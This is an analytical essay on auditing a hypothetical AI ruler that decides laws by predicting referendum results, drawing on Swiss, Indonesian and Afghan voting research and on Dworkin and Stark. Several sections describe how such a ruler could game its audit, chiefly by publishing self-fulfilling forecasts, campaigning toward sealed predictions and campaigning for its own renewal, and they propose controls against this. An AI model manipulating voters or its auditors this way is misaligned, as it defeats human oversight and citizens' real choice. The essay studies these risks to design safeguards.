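Audits face a more worrying problem when several different forecasts would each come true if published. Suppose publishing any forecast of 45 percent or less leads to a result of 44 percent, publishing any forecast of 55 or more leads to 56, and the result rises evenly in between. Forecasts of 44, 50 and 56 percent would then all come true. A ruler that wants the law to pass can publish 56, and the law will pass with 56 percent. The ruler can then correctly claim a perfect prediction, even though it chose the result by choosing which forecast to publish.

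This is a strong reason to keep predictions sealed until the count. The rules should also stop the ruler from hinting at what it expects, since a remark that "most people will welcome this law" would influence voters much as a published percentage would. Independent polls can continue because the ruler doesn't choose their results, although a capable ruler might influence those too.

The ruler still knows its prediction after sealing it, so it can follow the polls and campaign harder or more gently until they match the sealed figure. If it predicted that a measure would fail, it even has a reason to explain its own proposal badly.

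### Should the ruler keep quiet?

Forbidding the ruler from saying anything about a held-out decision would be a simple answer with two problems. People can hardly consent to a pension reform that nobody has explained to them, and the ruler may understand it better than anyone else. A silent ruler also couldn't answer its opponents' false claims about the reform, and the audit would count any votes lost to those claims against the ruler.

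However, the ruler has an interest in its prediction being right, and may also have an interest in the measure passing. Voters can't be relied on to filter out a misleading explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that false claims left people feeling just as well informed as true ones, so a voter could be misled by a long talk with the ruler and still come away confident and grateful.

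The best compromise is probably to let the ruler explain every decision before the draw. It would file a short public statement with each of the 1,000 entries in the register, without knowing which 60 will go to a vote. After the draw it would say nothing more, and an independent office would answer voters' questions. People would still hear the ruler's reasons, and the held-out decisions would get the same kind of explanation as the rest.

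A written statement should also have less influence than a conversation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But their results imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, so opponents should have equal space beside the ruler's statement.

### Silence by lot

Officials also need to know how much the ruler is influencing the votes. To separate influence from foresight, they need places where the ruler doesn't speak. Polling people on the day of the draw would let officials check whether opinion then moves towards the sealed prediction, but opinion would also move that way if an honest ruler had correctly foreseen how the debate would change people's minds.

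Suppose the country has 100 voting districts and the ruler seals a predicted yes share for each. For every question, dice rolls then determine the 50 districts where the ruler must stay silent, while it may campaign in the other 50. If the law gets 49 percent in the silent districts and 57 percent in the others, the campaign probably raised the yes share by about eight points.

A single vote would give only a rough answer. If support typically varies by eight points from one district to another, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between the two groups. Over 60 votes, with a new draw of districts each time, the margin of error on the average gap falls to about 0.4 points, so even a small but consistent influence would show up.

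All the votes would count towards the legal outcome, but auditors could score the ruler's predictions only against the silent districts. In this example, if the districts were the same size, the law would pass with 53 percent overall, but the ruler would still be marked wrong for predicting a majority that didn't exist without its campaign. Campaigning wouldn't improve its audit score, although it might still campaign to get the law passed.

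News crosses district borders, so people in the silent half would hear some of the campaign second-hand. That would shrink the gap and make the ruler look less influential than it is. Some citizens would also reasonably object to voting with less information than their neighbours.

A gap doesn't prove manipulation, since the ruler may have told people something true and useful. A third group of districts, which would get an explanation from independent experts instead of the ruler, could help distinguish the two. If support is 49 percent with no explanation, 56 with the experts' and 57 with the ruler's, most of the change probably came from information that the experts also thought important. If support in the experts' districts is only 50 percent, the ruler has persuaded people of something that the experts either left out or didn't believe.

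### Independent information and campaign limits

According to Kläy and colleagues, every Swiss voter receives the full text of the proposal by post, with arguments from both sides and the official recommendations, and campaigns may not advertise on radio or television. The politicians in their study apparently swayed voters anyway, so the same rules would probably not stop a superintelligence from swaying them too.

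More independent information might still reduce the ruler's influence, because the Swiss effect occurred mainly on complex questions. The effect was also larger when newspapers covered a vote less, although that difference could be due to chance. But it is hard to find someone independent who understands the proposal. If a law's supporters and opponents both used copies of the ruler to write their arguments, the ruler could give one side a better case without anyone noticing.

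Advertising rules also have to cover every channel. *The Direct Democracy Paradox* (Capozzi, 2025) examines 40,000 political advertisements that ran on Facebook and Instagram in Switzerland between 2021 and 2025. Proposals with relatively more advertising on the yes side passed more often, with a correlation of 0.39. This doesn't show that the advertisements worked, since popular proposals may attract more money. The right-wing Swiss People's Party reached mostly older men, while the Greens reached mostly younger women. A ruler could go further and tell every citizen something different, so the law should require it to publish every message it sends about a held-out decision.

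If a country lets the ruler campaign, it could limit the length and speed of the ruler's replies. The 2026 experiments suggest that this would remove the ruler's advantage over a skilled human debater. Officials would also have to limit the number of conversations, because the ruler could talk to everyone at once, while a human debater can talk to only a few people a day.

They could also require a month without campaigning before the vote. If a campaign's effect faded as it did in the 2025 experiments, about 60 percent of it would be gone by the vote. An eight-point gain would shrink to about three points, which would still be enough to pass the rent law.

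These limits can be enforced only if somebody notices when the ruler breaks them. Velez and colleagues point out that even hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can repeatedly ask it the same questions and check whether the answers change. In silent districts, inspectors could ask about the rent law and compare the answers with those the ruler gave before the draw. Like voting-machine testers, they would have to avoid being recognised.

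Rules that take effect at the draw can't undo earlier influence. A ruler that shaped the news and the schools for ten years might persuade the public of most of its views before it filed its first prediction. Voters in the silent districts would then approve its laws as readily as everyone else, and its predictions would be accurate for the whole register.

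## Village votes assigned by lot

Taking part in a vote might change how people regard the result. If so, a vote could give them something that a correct prediction doesn't, even when the ruler neither cheats nor campaigns. Nobody appears to have tested this by drawing national decisions at random for a referendum. Two experiments came close by using a lottery to assign villages either to vote on local building projects or to choose them through meetings.

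### Forty-nine villages in Indonesia

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 villages on Java, Sumatra and Sulawesi that were applying for money from a national development programme. Each village proposed two projects, such as a road or a water supply. One was a general project, and only women chose the other. In 32 villages, representatives made both choices at meetings, as usual. The other 17 held plebiscites, in which all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. Hamlets nominated candidate projects the same way under both systems.

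About 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups. An average of 807 people, 79 percent of those eligible, voted in each plebiscite.

The votes hardly changed what kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the choices in plebiscite villages and 61 percent in meeting villages. For the women's project, the figures were 47 and 32 percent, but with so few villages the difference could be due to chance. The votes changed locations more, putting general projects in smaller and more central hamlets and women's projects in poorer ones. Almost everyone Olken interviewed would rather have their second-choice kind of project in their own hamlet than their favourite kind too far away to use.

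Villagers were much happier with projects chosen by vote. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in plebiscite villages than in meeting villages, and 84 percent planned to contribute labour, compared with 70 percent in meeting villages.

To see how much of this came from the projects themselves, Olken adjusted for each project's type and location and for whether it was the respondent's favourite. The table shows how much a plebiscite raised the average answer on a 100-point scale.

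| Question | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Did the project match your wishes? | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Was the choice fair? | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Did it match the people's aspirations? | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | 10.3 | 8.7 |

More than three-quarters of each effect remained, although the first three became only borderline significant. Men's opinions of the women's project support the same conclusion. Women were happier with the project in plebiscite villages than in meeting villages, but men, who couldn't vote on it, were not.

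Private deals are another possible explanation. One village head persuaded people in a hamlet to vote for their neighbours' project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. People in plebiscite villages were also 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. But only two respondents in the survey said that anyone had offered villagers something for their support.

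The effect may not carry over to rich countries. Olken's estimates imply that a plebiscite raised perceived fairness by about 12 points in the poorer villages and not at all in the better-off ones. He also surveyed people soon after the choice, so the effect could have faded later.

### 250 villages in Afghanistan

*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) describes a larger experiment in 250 Afghan villages, which received an average of about $31,000 each for local projects. Half held secret-ballot referendums. The other half held open meetings, after which an elected village council chose the projects. The council drew up the list of candidate projects in both cases.

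About 61 percent of adults voted in the average referendum, and about a third attended the average meeting. At the meetings, around half of the council members spoke, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women.

Here the vote did change which projects villages chose. In an earlier draft, Beath and colleagues report that the top-priority project was the male elite's favourite in 37 percent of meeting villages, and that this share was 14.5 percentage points lower in referendum villages. Projects chosen by referendum were also about two-thirds farther from the headman's house, though this result is only borderline significant.

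Referendums reduced the elite's influence but didn't bring the top-priority project any closer to what ordinary men had said they wanted. The top-priority project was ordinary men's favourite in 33 percent of meeting villages and, if anything, less often in referendum villages. Referendum villages gave electricity top priority twice as often as meeting villages did, although few ordinary men had named it as their favourite. Women cast nearly half the votes, but the earlier survey had asked only male heads of household and prominent villagers of both sexes. Anyone using that survey to predict the referendums would have had no information about what ordinary women wanted.

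About a year after work on the projects began, the researchers asked villagers about their leaders' performance and their own economic situation. Answers averaged 0.084 standard deviations more favourable in referendum villages, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was still 0.073 after the researchers accounted for the type of project and whose favourite it was. Beath and colleagues call the evidence that the procedure itself mattered only suggestive, because the lottery didn't determine whose favourite was chosen.

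*Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), the final version of the paper, found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by referendum had a larger average impact. Villagers seem to have valued the vote for something other than better projects.

### What a prediction would leave out

Both experiments compared votes with meetings in which local leaders had most of the influence. Neither included villages where someone, like the ruler, correctly predicted the result of a vote and acted on the prediction without holding the vote. Villagers might like that less than a meeting, because none of them would take part, or more, because local leaders couldn't sway the result.

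If people value taking part, though, even a perfect predictor can't give them that. In Olken's data, people's answers about whether the choice matched their wishes rose by 8.2 points when their own favourite project was chosen, and by 5.0 points, more than half as much, when there was a plebiscite.

A country with holdout referendums could run the missing experiment cheaply, because it already chooses at random which questions go to voters. Pollsters could ask people how fair they found each of the 60 held-out decisions and 60 others drawn at random from those made without a vote. Where a vote agreed with the prediction, the country got the decision it would have got without voting. If people rated those decisions much fairer than the ones made without a vote, the vote itself would be the likely reason, provided few of the untested predictions were wrong.

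### No contract at all

People can be content with a decision that nobody had the right to make, so their satisfaction doesn't settle whether a predicted majority justifies a law. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a reason to doubt that such a majority does. John Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

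In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand and says the other would have agreed to this rule before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that the rule is fair. If the other player can show that it isn't, the imagined agreement adds nothing. In another example, Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned it was valuable. That doesn't make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

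He concedes that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that the man would have agreed to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one. The transfusion matched his will at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked. This example gives the ruler the best argument, because a prediction of consent also concerns what real people want now.

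A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient whether he wants a transfusion, but a government can ask its voters. A surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without asking would wrong him, even if the surgeon had correctly guessed that he would say yes. The transfusion also depends on only one person's will, whereas a prediction that 61 percent would approve a rent law implies that 39 percent would vote against it. And if the ruler seals a prediction in January and enforces it in June, after opinion has turned, it holds people to a choice they would no longer make.

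The philosopher Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends arguments from hypothetical consent, but her defence wouldn't help the ruler much. It covers theories based on what people would agree to if they were idealised to remove irrelevant influences on their choice. In politics, these theories are meant to justify general principles, such as a right to own property, which many different laws could satisfy. The ruler instead predicts how actual voters would decide on particular laws, even when prejudice or misinformation affects their votes. If the ruler correctly predicted that most people would vote to ban a minority's religion, that would not be an argument for the ban.

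### Voting for the procedure

People could instead give real consent by voting to adopt the whole system, so that the ruler may act on its predictions as long as it passes the audit. Dworkin accepts that a group's advance agreement on how to settle disputes is itself a powerful reason to settle them that way, even for members who misjudged their own interests. Stark gives the example of someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport in case the friend's car hasn't been repaired by then. That person has actually consented, even though the friend may never need the lift. Voters could likewise consent to a way of deciding questions that nobody has thought of yet.

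Such consent covers only what voters agreed to. Before adopting the system, they would need to know which subjects the ruler may decide, how many errors the audit allows and what happens if the ruler fails it. If the ruler later keeps decisions off the register, it is acting outside the agreement. People who voted against the system or were too young to vote haven't agreed to it, but that is true of most constitutions.

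Voters also need to be able to change their minds about the ruler. The ruler must never use predictions to decide whether they have, because it would then be judging its own authority. The country could hold a real vote every four years, and the ruler's authority would end unless a majority renewed it. Between votes, the ruler would make about 3,760 decisions without a referendum, so citizens should be able to force an earlier vote by petition.

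Even a legal right to withdraw can become useless. After twenty years, few people might know how to run a ministry, and voters might keep the ruler because they saw no alternative. Maintaining a parliament and a civil service that could take over would be expensive, but without them a vote to renew would be weak evidence that people wanted the ruler. The ruler could also campaign for its own renewal, so the limits on campaigning about held-out decisions should apply to this vote too.

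### Claiming only accuracy

The ruler could instead stop claiming consent and claim only that its predictions are accurate. The audit tests only that second claim, and Dworkin's objection doesn't affect it. Accurate predictions are still useful to a government. If most people want a rent law, that is a reason to pass it even though nobody has consented to it, and elected governments often follow opinion polls for the same reason.

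But a government gets the right to make laws by winning an election, not a poll. A ruler that claimed only that its predictions were accurate would need authority from somewhere else, such as a vote for the procedure or, on Raz's view, a good enough track record. When describing its decisions, it would also have to say "We predict that 61 percent would vote yes," which auditors can check, rather than "the people have consented," which goes beyond anything the auditors measured.

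### The 60 and the 940

Even if voters adopt the system, it will treat similar decisions differently. Suppose the ruler plans to close two similar hospitals, one in the north and one in the south, and predicts that a majority would approve each closure. A dice roll sends only the northern closure to a referendum. Voters reject it, so the northern hospital stays open while the southern one shuts.

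The draw was fair in that both closures had the same 6 percent chance of a vote. People in the south lost the chance to take part, and if the prediction for the south was wrong, they also lost a hospital that voters would have saved. With an error rate of 2 percent, about 19 of the 940 decisions would be wrong in this way each year. Nobody could identify all of them, but people in the south would have good reason to suspect that their closure was among them.

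When a vote contradicts a prediction, officials should also hold votes on any closely similar decisions that can still be reversed. Citizens could have the right to force a vote on any other decision by collecting signatures, as the Swiss can for new federal laws. Auditors would have to leave these extra votes out of the error rate, because they weren't chosen by lot.

People don't get an equal say just because every decision is equally likely to go to a vote. If only one decision a year mainly concerns fishermen, such a decision will go to a vote about once every 17 years. Even then, the rest of the country could outvote them.

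The 60 votes may also do little to make the other 940 decisions seem legitimate. Voting on their village's general project made the Indonesian men no happier with the women's project, on which they had no vote.

### When people lose

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 online workers to test whether AI could strengthen losers' consent. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and their views on work-related policies, such as raising the minimum wage. A language model then used the transcripts to predict how strongly each person would support particular proposals.

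Some participants explored a chart of these predictions, where they could hear people with different views describe their experiences. Every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust and thought better of people who disagreed with them. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with those people, since hearing opposing views sometimes made the divisions clearer.

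The experiment didn't compare AI decisions with the same decisions made by human officials or by referendum, so it can't show which kind of decision people would accept most readily. The participants also had little at stake, and losing an argument about the minimum wage in a study is easier to accept than losing a hospital.

The ruler could still use the method by publishing, alongside each decision, the experiences of people on both sides. The tool also let users correct its prediction of their own views, and the ruler could do the same. For held-out decisions, it could allow corrections only after the count, because showing predicted support earlier would reveal the sealed prediction.

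A display like this could also lead people to accept a decision based on a wrong prediction. Suppose 60 percent of people oppose a law, but the ruler tells them they are in the minority and plays them moving stories from its supporters. Many might then accept a law they would have defeated in a vote. A survey showing that people regard the ruler's decisions as legitimate therefore can't replace counting votes.
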